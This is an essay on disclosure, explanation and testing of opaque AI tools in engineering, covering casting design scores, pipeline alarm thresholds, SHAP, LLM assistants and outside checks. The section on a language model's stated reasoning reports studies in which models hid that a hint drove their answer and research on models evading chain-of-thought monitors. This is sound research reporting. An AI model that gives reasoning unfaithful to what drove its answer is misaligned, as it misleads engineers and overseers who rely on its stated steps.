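Suppose the engineer in Florida asks a generative design program for castings that can carry 300 kN, and it finds five. The program wants a low cost and a large margin of strength, and combines them in a score:

*S* = *w* × (14,000 − cost)/6,000 + (1 − *w*) × (margin − 10)/50

Here *w* is the weight on cost. The fractions convert dollars and percentages to a scale from 0 (the worst of the five designs) to 1 (the best). All the figures are invented.

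| Design | Cost ($) | Margin over 300 kN (%) | Score, *w* = 0.8 | Score, *w* = 0.5 | Score, *w* = 0.4 | Score, *w* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| B | 9,000 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| C | 10,000 | 33 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| D | 11,000 | 45 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| E | 14,000 | 60 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The program recommends A, B, D or E depending on a weight that the engineer may never see. If the weight on cost is 0.8 and the program displays only the two best designs, the engineer sees A and B but does not learn that another $2,000 would raise B's margin from 30 to 45 per cent.

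No value of *w* puts C first, although no other design is both cheaper and stronger. This is a known property of weighted sums, which can rank a reasonable compromise below other designs whatever the weights. An engineer with a budget of exactly $10,000 would choose C, because it gives the largest margin within that budget.

An engineer who knows the weight still cannot reconstruct the ranking. Suppose the program also considers a sixth casting that costs $20,000 and has the same margin as E. It is a worse choice than E because it costs more, but it stretches the cost scale, so cost differences between the other designs affect their scores less. With *w* still at 0.5, E's score rises to 0.75 and B's only to 0.66, and the program now recommends E.

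Constraints remove designs before the tool scores them. If the vendor requires a margin of at least 25 per cent, the tool drops design A, and if the vendor caps the cost at $12,000, it also drops design E. Either limit may be sensible, but the engineer sees only a shorter list, without the reason for it. The objective may also omit something; this one counts only the purchase price, so a casting that is cheap to make but hard to inspect for cracks scores well.

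### When to dig up a pipe

An alarm threshold is the level of predicted risk at which a program tells the user to act. Suppose an inspection tool has travelled through a pipeline, and a model estimates the probability *p* that each mark the tool found on the pipe wall is a dangerous defect. The operator can excavate the pipe or leave it. The usual principle is to choose the option with the lower expected cost. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out this principle for classifiers in general.

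Let *C*_FP be the cost of a needless excavation (a false positive) and *C*_FN the net cost of a missed defect (a false negative). The second is a net cost because the operator would have had to pay for digging and repair even after a correct warning, so that expense comes off the cost of the failure. An operator who digs has a probability of 1 − *p* of wasting *C*_FP. One who leaves the pipe has a probability of *p* of losing *C*_FN. Digging is cheaper on average when

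*p* × *C*_FN > (1 − *p*) × *C*_FP

and collecting the terms in *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > *C*_FP / (*C*_FP + *C*_FN)

Suppose a needless excavation costs $50,000 and a missed defect costs $5 million. The threshold is then 50,000 / 5,050,000, or about 1 per cent. Many classifiers use 50 per cent by default, but *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) points out that this is correct only when the two errors cost the same.

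If a survey finds 1,000 marks, each with a 5 per cent probability of being dangerous, an operator with a 1 per cent threshold digs at all of them, finds about 50 defects and wastes about $47.5 million digging at the other 950. An operator with a 50 per cent threshold digs at none and can expect to lose about $250 million.

An engineer who knows the threshold can also calculate the cost ratio it implies. A threshold *t* implies that a missed defect costs (1 − *t*)/*t* times as much as a needless excavation, so the ratio is 9 at 10 per cent and 99 at 1 per cent. The right ratio varies along the pipeline. If a rupture beside a school would cost $50 million, the threshold there should be about 0.1 per cent. A vendor cannot know these costs, and if the program displays only "dig" or "monitor", the operator cannot apply them either.

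### Calibration

The threshold rule works only if the model's probabilities are calibrated. This means that about 1 per cent of the marks given a probability of 1 per cent turn out to be dangerous, and likewise at every other level. Many models produce a score between 0 and 1 that is not calibrated. *To do or not to do* (2021) notes that such scores allow a user to rank cases but not to apply a cost threshold.

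For example, an overconfident model might assign a 0.5 per cent probability of danger to marks of which 2 per cent are dangerous. On average, leaving one of these marks costs $100,000 (2 per cent of $5 million), while digging wastes $49,000. The operator should dig, but the model's figure is below the threshold for digging. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives such miscalibration as a reason that fixed cost thresholds fail to guarantee error rates.

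Scores can also be too high. Because dangerous defects are rare, a vendor may train a classifier on equal numbers of defective and sound examples. If only 1 per cent of real marks are dangerous, and the defects look alike in both settings, the odds implied by the score are 99 times too high. A score of 50 per cent then corresponds to a real probability of about 1 per cent. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, gives the general form of this correction. The default cut-off of 50 per cent, which looked reckless above, would be almost exactly right for this pipeline. An engineer who knows the cut-off but not the proportion of defects in the training data cannot tell whether the tool is too lax or well set.

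Calibration also describes only averages. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) stresses that it does not guarantee an accurate probability for each individual case. Of the marks that a model rates at 1 per cent, half may have a true probability of 0.2 per cent and half 1.8 per cent. The model is calibrated, but an operator with better information would dig at only the half with the higher probability.

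Showing that a model is calibrated near 1 per cent takes a lot of evidence. If an operator excavated 1,000 marks rated at that level, it would expect ten defects if the model is calibrated, but chance alone could easily produce anything from four to sixteen. Operators also seldom excavate marks below the threshold, so they have few records that would show whether the model rates dangerous marks too low. A vendor's claim of calibration at low probabilities is weak evidence unless the vendor also states how many excavations support it.

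### Codes and standards inside the program

When a program checks a design against a building code, the edition it uses is a decision criterion. If the Toronto slab strip had to carry 600 kN, a program using the 2014 ACI code would pass it and one using the 2019 edition would fail it. The engineer needs to know the edition, any local amendments and whether the program applies the standard in full.

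Written documentation can also be wrong. Autodesk's Forma, a program for planning building sites, has a "rapid" wind analysis that uses AI to predict wind speed and pedestrian comfort. Autodesk's *Wind analysis in Forma Site Design* calls these results more directional than those of the slower simulation and recommends them for use during active design. A user called oduijl pointed out on Autodesk's forum that the documented comfort thresholds were wrong, and an Autodesk engineer confirmed it. The documentation gave 10 per cent for "walking" and 15 per cent for "uncomfortable", but the correct figures were 20 per cent and more than 20 per cent. The engineer added that the calculation had used the correct thresholds throughout and that the program did not fully support the Dutch wind standard, NEN 8100.

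The mistake did not affect the calculation, but an architect who relied on the documentation could have redesigned a courtyard because of a 17 per cent result that the program classed as suitable for walking. The user could find the error only because Autodesk had published the figures.

### Why an assistant gives different answers to the same question

The criteria of an assistant built on a large language model are harder to list because many of them are text. When an engineer asks such an assistant for the minimum concrete cover over the steel in a foundation, the model usually receives much more than the question.

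The vendor normally adds hidden instructions, called a system prompt, which may tell the model to be brief, to prefer certain sources or to decline some requests. Such an instruction can act as a decision criterion. In April 2026, Anthropic told its programming assistant, Claude Code, to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. In an engineering assistant, a similar limit could lead the model to omit an assumption it would otherwise have stated.

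Many assistants also search a library for passages that resemble the question and give the model the best matches. If the library contains two editions of a code, their clauses on concrete cover will probably have similar wording, and similarity to the question does not show which is current. The answer may then depend on which edition ranked first in the search. The engineer can check this if the assistant displays the passages it retrieved.

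The model then writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a score *z*, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

The model draws the next token at random from these probabilities. The setting *T* is called the temperature. Suppose the model gives a 70 per cent probability to "50" millimetres and 30 per cent to "75" at *T* = 1. Two engineers who ask the same question will get different answers 42 per cent of the time. Lowering *T* to 0.5 changes the probabilities to about 84 and 16 per cent, and the answers differ about 26 per cent of the time. A temperature near zero almost always produces the more likely answer, which makes the assistant more consistent but no more accurate. The vendor often chooses this setting.

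Experiments confirm that answers vary substantially and that the amount depends on the task. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) describes a test in which a DeepSeek model answered the same 44 questions about a scientific paper eight times. The average similarity between two runs was 0.664, on a scale where 1 means identical. Questions that asked for an explanation varied more than those that asked for a fact. *Reliability of Large Language Models for Design Synthesis* (2026) found that Claude's software designs were consistent when the same prompt was repeated but changed when it was reworded, while Gemini's varied in both cases. An engineer who asks only once cannot see how much the answer would change if the question were repeated or reworded.

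When an engineer asks the assistant for its reasons, it generates a post hoc explanation, not a record of the instructions and passages behind the answer. Developers can avoid part of this problem by moving the criteria out of the model. In the structural design study mentioned above, language models that worked without outside checks met the code in 56.8 per cent of cases. The figure rose to 98.6 per cent when a separate program checked each design and returned the failures for correction. An engineer can read the rules in such a program if the vendor discloses them.

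### Updates that undo earlier checks

An engineer can learn a lot about a tool with hidden criteria by testing it, but the results apply only to the version tested. Suppose the engineer in Florida compares the casting program with twenty laboratory tests in January and finds it accurate. If the vendor retrains the model or moves the limit for the green mark in March, those comparisons no longer support a drawing sealed in April, and the engineer may not know about the change.

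Engineering software already changes in this way. Fusion, Autodesk's program for designing and manufacturing parts, installs updates automatically, and Autodesk's *How to check for updates in Fusion* (2024) warns that a hotfix does not change the version number. After the update of 19 May 2025, a programmer reported in *createThumbnail API Method Behavior Changed After Recent Fusion Update* (2025) that a function for producing preview images behaved differently. The programmer could trace the fault to build 2602.0.71 because build 2601.1.37 had worked. A strength prediction that had fallen by 5 per cent would be harder to notice than a faulty preview image, because it would look as plausible as the old one. Learned models in engineering software change too. Autodesk (2024) announced that Forma's rapid wind analysis could cover much larger areas "with improved accuracy". An architect who had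 compared the older version with full simulations would have to repeat the comparison to know how far it still held.

The best-documented recent case comes from programming. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning level from high to medium to reduce delays, and explained this in the program. On 26 March it introduced a change meant to clear old reasoning from idle sessions once, but a bug cleared it at every turn, so the assistant lost track of why it was doing things. On 16 April Anthropic added the instruction to keep answers short.

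Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from that instruction. Performance later fell by 3 per cent in one of a broader set of tests, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The company had struggled at first to tell the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and needed more than a week to find the cause of the bug. A customer with less information would have found both tasks harder. All three changes were in the product built around the models, and Anthropic reported that its programming interface, through which other companies' software calls the models directly, was unaffected.

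Version pinning fixes only the model. It means requesting a specific version instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer one. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) gives the example of "gpt-4o", which can change without notice, and "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", which identifies a fixed snapshot. Pinning the model would not have protected Claude Code's users from the changes to its settings and instructions. An engineer needs a fixed version of the whole product, including its prompt, document library and thresholds, which usually only the vendor can provide.

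Where a vendor does not offer fixed versions, a firm can keep a set of past cases and run them again after each update. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, measures the change by the proportion of requests whose outcome differs between one version and the next:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

where *g*ₜ(*x*) is the outcome that version *t* gives for request *x*. If the marks on 6 of 200 stored castings change colour, *D* is 3 per cent, and the engineer knows which six to examine. They may have changed for the better. The measure also misses a predicted strength that falls from 420 to 380 kN while the mark stays green, so the firm should compare the numbers as well.

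Random sampling in language models complicates the comparison. An assistant that gives the 70:30 answers described above would show a *D* of 42 per cent on that question even if nothing had changed. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, recommend running each case several times, scoring different kinds of risk separately and holding back an update that falls below a set standard. In their small trial, a database function written by one Claude model passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspected an unannounced change by the provider, but with only three to five runs of each prompt, chance is also a plausible explanation.

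Rankings of assets are harder to check because the assets also change. *Implementation and Calibration of a Laser Crack Measurement System* reports that after Delaware's transport department adopted a laser system for measuring cracks, its pavement scores no longer followed the expected trend, and a project team had to find and reduce the differences. A water utility whose failure scores jump after a software update would likewise have to work out whether the pipes or the program had changed. PHMSA's yearly list of changes makes this easier. For example, it shows that in 2025 the agency changed its incident scoring so that several incidents in five years always count for more than one.

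Logging preserves the evidence for a particular decision. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), which tested language models on flawed engineering questions, stored a fingerprint of each prompt, the model's identifier, the version of the surrounding software where available, and the time each call took. For a sealed design, the engineer would also need the full input and output, the date, the settings, the code edition and any documents that the assistant retrieved. If the vendor later admits that one build was faulty, the firm can use the logs to find every job that used it.

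A log does not guarantee that anyone can repeat the calculation. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), another study of hosted models, treats its stored measurements as the reference for its results because the models change over time. Contracts seldom prevent such changes. According to a guide to AI contracts on Mondaq, a legal publishing site, durable agreements let suppliers make updates without the customer's consent, require notice only of changes that materially affect functionality, security or outputs, and limit support for old versions. If a dispute arises over the casting twenty years after construction, the version that predicted 420 kN will probably no longer run anywhere, and the engineer will have only the records kept at the time.

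## Whether explanations help an engineer find errors

A vendor that keeps its training data and decision criteria secret can still attach an explanation to every output. The casting program might show its prediction of 420 kN with a bar chart of how much each property of the casting raised or lowered it. This is a post hoc explanation, which a program generates after the model has made its prediction. Such an explanation can misdescribe what the model did, and even an accurate one might not help the engineer in Florida spot a wrong prediction.

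### How SHAP divides a prediction among its inputs

Many such charts come from SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. It divides the difference between the model's average prediction, called the base value, and the prediction being explained among the inputs.

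Suppose the casting model uses only the wall thickness *t* in millimetres and the strength of the steel *s* in MPa, and predicts a failure load in kilonewtons of

*P* = *t* × *s* / 60

The castings in the vendor's data average 30 millimetres and 300 MPa, and the two properties vary independently. The engineer's casting has walls of 70 millimetres and steel of 360 MPa. SHAP needs the average prediction for each state of knowledge about it:

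| Known about the casting | Average prediction (kN) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 |
| Thickness only | 350 |
| Steel only | 180 |
| Both | 420 |

If the calculation takes the thickness first, thickness adds 200 kN and the steel then adds 70 kN. If it takes the steel first, the steel adds 30 kN and thickness then adds 240 kN. SHAP averages the two orders, so it attributes 220 kN to thickness and 50 kN to the steel. With the base value of 150 kN, these add up to 420 kN.

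With more inputs, SHAP averages over every possible order. For input *i* of *M*, the result is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where *S* runs over all groups of the other inputs, |*S*| is the number of inputs in the group, and *v*(*S*) is the average prediction when only those inputs are known. Twenty inputs form more than a million groups, so programs usually estimate the result from a sample.

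The chart shows how the model's output depends on its inputs. An engineer would notice at once if stronger steel lowered the predicted strength, or if the drawing number contributed 40 kN. But the chart does not show whether the dependence is physically right. Thick castings cool slowly and are more likely to contain pores, so a 70-millimetre wall may carry less per millimetre than a 30-millimetre one. If the thickest casting in the vendor's data measured 40 millimetres, the model had no example to learn this from, and the chart would not reveal the gap. SHAP would also have accurately shown how each input contributed to the 2014 ACI formula's prediction for the Toronto slab strip, even though that prediction was far too high.

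The chart also depends on the castings that the vendor chooses for comparison. If the vendor used heavier castings, averaging 60 millimetres thick, the base value would be 300 kN, thickness would contribute 55 kN and the steel 65 kN. The steel would appear to matter more than thickness, although neither the model nor the casting had changed. An engineer who doesn't know the comparison set can't interpret the bars properly.

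*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight competing versions of SHAP, which differ in what they substitute for an unknown input. One version substitutes values that usually accompany the known inputs, and its results reflect correlations in the data more than the model's behaviour. In the beam tests, where deep beams tended to have little steel, that version could attribute an effect to depth when the model based it on the steel.

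For images and three-dimensional shapes, the usual explanation is a heatmap, which colours the regions that most influenced the output. *Toward Generalizable Graph Learning for 3D Engineering AI* (2026), a study of learned models for engineering simulation, notes that such tools are often not connected to engineering terms or physically meaningful parts of the design.

### The case for models that people can read

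Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against adding explanations to a model that nobody can understand. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If explanations agree with the model 90 per cent of the time, the user can't tell which 10 per cent are wrong. Heatmaps show which part of an image the model uses, but not how the model uses it. In one of her examples, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on a photograph of a dog.

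Rudin would instead restrict the form of the model so that people can read it. The model might be a short list of rules, a sum of a few terms, or one whose predicted strength can never fall as thickness rises. She calls it a myth that such models must be less accurate. For tabular data with meaningful columns, she finds little difference in accuracy between complex and simple methods.

Her evidence includes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data were messy, with free-text trouble tickets and accounting records of cables going back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. The team gained much more by reading the results, which exposed mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen. The most accurate models were sparse ones that the team had improved in this way.

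Rudin also discusses COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 items of information. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A model made of three rules that use only age and the number of past crimes was equally accurate. Rudin sees no clear way for a company to profit from a model that simple, so vendors have a reason to keep theirs complicated or secret.

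One objection to Rudin's case for readable models is that complex models are sometimes more accurate. Lundberg and Lee developed SHAP because they believed that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern data sets. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains on images, though she thinks researchers can build some readability into those models too. Her case is therefore strongest for ranking pipes or transformers by likelihood of failure, where the data are tables of age, material and past repairs. It is weaker for weld radiographs, or for a surrogate that predicts air pressure at thousands of points on a car, although the engineer can use the slow simulation as a readable alternative to the surrogate.

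Simple models can also rest on bad data, as the old ACI formula rested on tests of shallow beams. A model trained on the water utility's incomplete records could be a single sentence, "nine pipes in ten last seventy years," and an engineer would not find the error by reading it. Rudin's team in New York found such errors because it could compare the model with the records. A customer who could read the model but had no access to the data could do only part of that work.

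### Whether a language model's stated reasoning is accurate

Assistants built on language models can write out the steps that lead to an answer, and an engineer may read these steps as a calculation sheet. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested how far these steps reveal what determined the answer. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. When the hint led a model to change its answer to the hinted one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. In the other cases, the reasoning gave different grounds for an answer that the hint had caused.

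Both models are now old, and the percentages may not hold for current ones. The test also used hints that a model could follow without step-by-step reasoning. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, distinguish reasoning that only justifies an answer from reasoning the model needs to reach it. They found that it is much harder for models to hide what they are doing when the task is too hard to solve without written steps.

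If an AI assistant calculates a bending moment in six lines, an engineer can check each line, even if the lines don't record what happened inside the model. But when the assistant recommends 50 millimetres of concrete cover and adds that this suits the exposure conditions, that explanation may only justify a figure that came from an outdated clause or the engineer's own earlier guess.

### Experiments with people who review predictions

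Even a faithful explanation may not help its reader. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues recruited 1,250 people online to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but the model had two inputs for some people and eight for others. Half of the people with a model saw its coefficients, and the other half saw only its predicted price.

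The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who could see the model's coefficients, including the $350,000 per bathroom, corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States, gave the same result. People who saw a clear model with two inputs were better at guessing its predictions, but they followed its good predictions no more closely than people who saw the opaque model with eight inputs.

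These participants were members of the public who earned $2.50 each. Experts doing their own work may behave differently. Nine of the studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and four did not. Those four all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three of the nine did too, and their evidence for the bias was much weaker.

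Experts can also miss a model's errors, even when they are shown explanations. Jabbour and colleagues (2023, *JAMA*) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases with chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0 per cent of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that reported pneumonia in every patient over a certain age, reduced accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the researchers added heatmaps that highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the level without AI, and the difference between the two reductions was small enough to be due to chance.

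More recently, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested SHAP itself. They collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who had to decide whether each case was risky. Sometimes the reviewers saw only the model's score, and sometimes they also saw a chart from one of eight versions of SHAP. No version reliably improved accuracy. Three versions substantially raised the reviewers' confidence, multiplying the odds of a higher confidence rating by between 1.49 and 1.58. The accuracy estimates were imprecise, so the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm, but a vendor can't cite it as evidence that a SHAP chart helps people catch errors.

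Explanations do not always raise confidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants welcomed the explanations, and eye-tracking confirmed that they looked at them, but neither their acceptance of the advice nor their confidence changed significantly.

Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert (2025) ran the experiment closest to engineering design, reported in *Adopting "blackbox" engineering advice*. They asked 90 people, mostly engineering students who had taken at least one course in solid mechanics, to choose the better of two jet-engine brackets. The participants could rotate each bracket and see its mass and its deflection under load. A simulated AI tool recommended one of the two. When one bracket was better than the other, the tool was right 71 per cent of the time.

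In the second experiment, which added manufacturing time as a third objective, about half of the 57 participants also saw an example of another bracket that the tool would recommend. Their median accuracy was 75 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for those who saw no example. When the tool was wrong, the medians were 83 per cent with the example and 67 per cent without it. But each person saw only about six wrong recommendations, so the gap amounts to judging one more pair of brackets correctly, and Nandy and colleagues found no evidence that the examples changed decisions. The examples were also weak explanations, because the researchers picked them at random from brackets of the same overall rank, and an example might look nothing like the bracket in question.

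The participants' main fault was ignoring good advice, and other reviewers do the same. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong advice from an AI tool in 9.0 per cent of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. If a tool is usually right, an explanation that makes people trust it more may therefore improve their results without helping them find its errors.

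### Where explanations did help

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that show both effects. In the first, workers at a Siemens electronics factory each inspected 200 product images for missing or faulty components. All of them saw an AI model's quality score and a reference picture of a sound product, and some also saw a heatmap of where the defect might be. In the second, radiologists each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions, with a similar score and, for some, a heatmap.

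| | Factory workers, score only | Factory workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (%) | 88.6 | 96.3 | 79.1 | 83.8 |
| Correct predictions accepted (%) | 93.5 | 98.6 | 72.4 | 82.1 |
| Wrong predictions overruled (%) | 86.4 | 96.9 | 57.7 | 50.8 |

(Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on sound cases and accuracy on defective ones.) With heatmaps, the factory workers became better at accepting correct predictions and overruling wrong ones, and spent no longer on each image. The radiologists also became more accurate overall, but only because they accepted more correct predictions; they overruled fewer wrong ones. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes another experiment, which found even less benefit. AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading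 brain scans from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent, and adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5, which was not a significant further gain.

The difference probably arose because the factory workers could check what the heatmap indicated more easily than the radiologists could. A factory worker can compare the coloured spot with the reference picture and see whether a component is missing. A radiologist still has to decide whether the shadow in the coloured part of a lung is a lesion, which is the original problem. This fits earlier research, summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the same reason why people with explanations so rarely outperform both the AI and unaided people.

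If the tool marks a suspected crack, a weld inspector can check it by grinding it out or scanning it again, so the inspector is in the same position as the factory worker. The engineer with the casting is worse off than the radiologist, because no measurement can confirm that thickness contributed 220 kN.

### Information that helps a reviewer reject a wrong output

Warnings about unusual cases have direct experimental support. In the fourth experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, seeing the coefficients did essentially no harm to people who were also shown a note that the apartment's combination of rooms was unusual. The equivalent for the casting is a warning that no casting in the training data had walls thicker than 40 millimetres.

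Reviewers also do better if they make their own estimate before seeing the prediction. In the third apartment experiment, 1,000 people first estimated every price, and those who then saw a clear model corrected its mistakes better than people shown one in the first two experiments. Because this compares separate experiments, it is weaker evidence than the result for warnings. *Trusting the Tool* also lists estimating first among measures that reduce over-reliance. An engineer can do this without the vendor's help by roughly calculating the casting's strength by hand before running the program.

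An AI tool's stated assumptions and sources help a reviewer find errors if the reviewer can check them against something outside the tool. *Prudent AI Integration in Technical Decision-Making* (2026), a case study of the wiring for a household heat pump, warns that plausible AI recommendations often rest on incomplete assumptions. An electrician can compare an assumed current with the manufacturer's plate, and a structural engineer can look up a cited clause in the current code. Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* (2026), a guide for architects, says that an architect need not understand how a tool works internally but should be able to test its output, recognise its limits and withhold approval.

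There is much less evidence that SHAP charts and fluent accounts of reasoning help engineers reject wrong advice. They can still help a developer find a model that uses the wrong inputs, and an engineer who sees an absurd bar in a chart should act on it. But a sensible-looking chart is weak evidence that the prediction is right, because a model that extrapolates badly can produce one too. A wrong explanation can do harm even when the advice is correct. In *Don't be Fooled* (2024), a study of 160 people, those who received correct advice with incorrect explanations picked up flawed reasoning and understood the task less well afterwards. Junior engineers who learn from a tool's explanations run the same risk.

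*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity for independent evaluation, whether or not the system is explainable. An audit of the casting would benefit more from the five most similar castings in the vendor's data, with their measured failure loads, than from a chart of contributions. The engineer could see how thick those castings were and compare their failure loads with the 420 kN. This advantage is inferred from what helped the factory workers and the people pricing apartments, since none of the experiments above gave engineers real test results of this kind.

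## Testing a tool without seeing inside it

The engineer in Florida could ignore the vendor's explanation and check only whether the 420 kN figure is right. This is outside testing, which means judging a tool only by its outputs for chosen inputs. It requires neither the training data nor the decision criteria, so if it were always enough, vendors would have little reason to disclose either.

### The case for judging a tool by its results

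Engineers already rely on products whose makers keep secrets. A concrete supplier need not reveal an admixture's recipe, because the engineer can have cylinders of the concrete crushed to test its strength. A laboratory can calibrate a load cell against known weights without opening it. The same reasoning applies to software. An engineer is responsible for a roof's strength whichever tool calculated it, so an engineer who has checked the result has met that obligation. Checking the result can also catch faults that disclosure would miss, such as a programming error in a model with excellent training data, and it doesn't require the vendor's cooperation.

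Many of the people interviewed for ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) hold similar views. The institute, the research arm of an American association of engineering firms, spoke to 21 people from engineering firms, public infrastructure owners, technology vendors, consultancies, insurance, law and licensing. "I care whether the answer is right," said one infrastructure owner, who did not mind whether a firm used AI. A vendor advised, "Trust but verify." Leaders of engineering firms compared AI with structural analysis software, which engineers use but treat with professional scepticism. Lawyers and insurers said that liability arises when an engineer fails to review an output, not simply because the AI made a mistake.

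The institute cautions that it chose its interviewees for their experience and did not measure how common their views are. The licensing participants also wanted more than a correct answer. They said that responsible charge goes beyond reviewing the finished work, and that engineers must know enough to evaluate an AI-assisted analysis independently. The institute also expects review to become harder as the tools improve, because the remaining errors will be subtle and the output persuasive. Even an owner who cares only about getting a correct answer needs someone who can check it.

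### Results an engineer can check now, and results that take decades

Suppose a generative design program proposes a steel frame. One of its beams spans 8 metres between simple supports and must carry a design load of 20 kN per metre. The program may have compared thousands of frames, but the engineer has to check only the one it proposes. The greatest bending moment in the beam is

*M* = *wL*²/8 = 20 × 8²/8 = 160 kN·m

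If the beam's section modulus is 600 cm³, the maximum stress is 160 kN·m divided by 600 cm³, or about 267 MPa. Steel with a yield strength of 355 MPa can withstand that. With similar checks of deflection, buckling and the connections, the engineer can show that the frame is adequate without knowing how the program found it.

Plasticity theory makes such a check stronger for ductile steel. According to the lower-bound theorem, a frame will carry its loads if some set of internal forces balances those loads and nowhere exceeds the strength of the steel, provided that nothing buckles or fractures first. The engineer can therefore accept forces calculated by an opaque program after checking that they balance the loads and that the steel can resist them. The check does not show whether a hidden weight on cost led the program to reject a better frame.

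Remaining life is much harder to check. Suppose a model predicts that a corroded pipe will last another 45 years. Its wall was 10 millimetres thick when new, is 7 millimetres thick after 30 years, and must not fall below 5. The pipe has lost 0.1 millimetres a year on average, and at that rate it has 20 years left. This gap is a good reason to question the model's prediction, but it does not show which estimate is right. A repaired coating may have slowed the corrosion, or a local pit may be growing faster than the average. As with a ranking of water mains, engineers will find out only decades later, if at all.

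A utility can test a tool that ranks water mains by risk of failure against past bursts. For example, it could give the tool only the records up to the end of 2015, have it rank 10,000 mains, and count how many have burst since then. If 200 burst, and 70 of those were among the 500 ranked highest, the ranking contains real information, because a random order would have put only about 10 there. But a simple rule, such as ranking the oldest cast-iron mains highest, might have put 60 there, and a difference of ten could easily be due to chance.

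Leakage can spoil this test if the vendor trained the model on records up to 2025 from many utilities, including this one. The utility cannot rule that out from the outputs alone, so it has to ask the vendor which records and years were in the training data.

### Ways to test a tool from outside

The most direct method is recalculation, in which the engineer solves the problem again by hand, with a conventional program or with a physical test. This check should not share the tool's faults. If two vendors trained their models on the same published beam tests, agreement between the models is weak evidence, because both may make the same mistake on deep beams.

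Benchmark problems with known answers, such as the cantilever, work well for conventional programs. But a learned model may have been trained on a published benchmark, so it could give the Toronto strip's 685 kN without being able to predict the strength of any other slab. A firm's own unpublished tests make better benchmarks.

An engineer can run some tests without knowing the correct answer. Many surrogates predict forces or pressures throughout a body, and these must obey equilibrium. If the engineer applies a vertical load of 300 kN to a casting on two supports, and the predicted vertical reactions are 140 and 130 kN, then 30 kN is missing and the prediction is wrong. For a model of flow through a pipe junction, the engineer can check that as much water leaves as enters. A prediction can pass such a test and still be wrong, since reactions of 100 and 200 kN also add up to 300 kN, even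 if the supports don't actually share the load that way.

Symmetry provides another test. A mirror image of the casting has the same strength as the original, and so does the original turned through 90 degrees together with its loads. If the model predicts 420 kN for the original and 395 kN for its mirror image, at least one prediction is wrong by 12.5 kN or more, whatever the true strength is.

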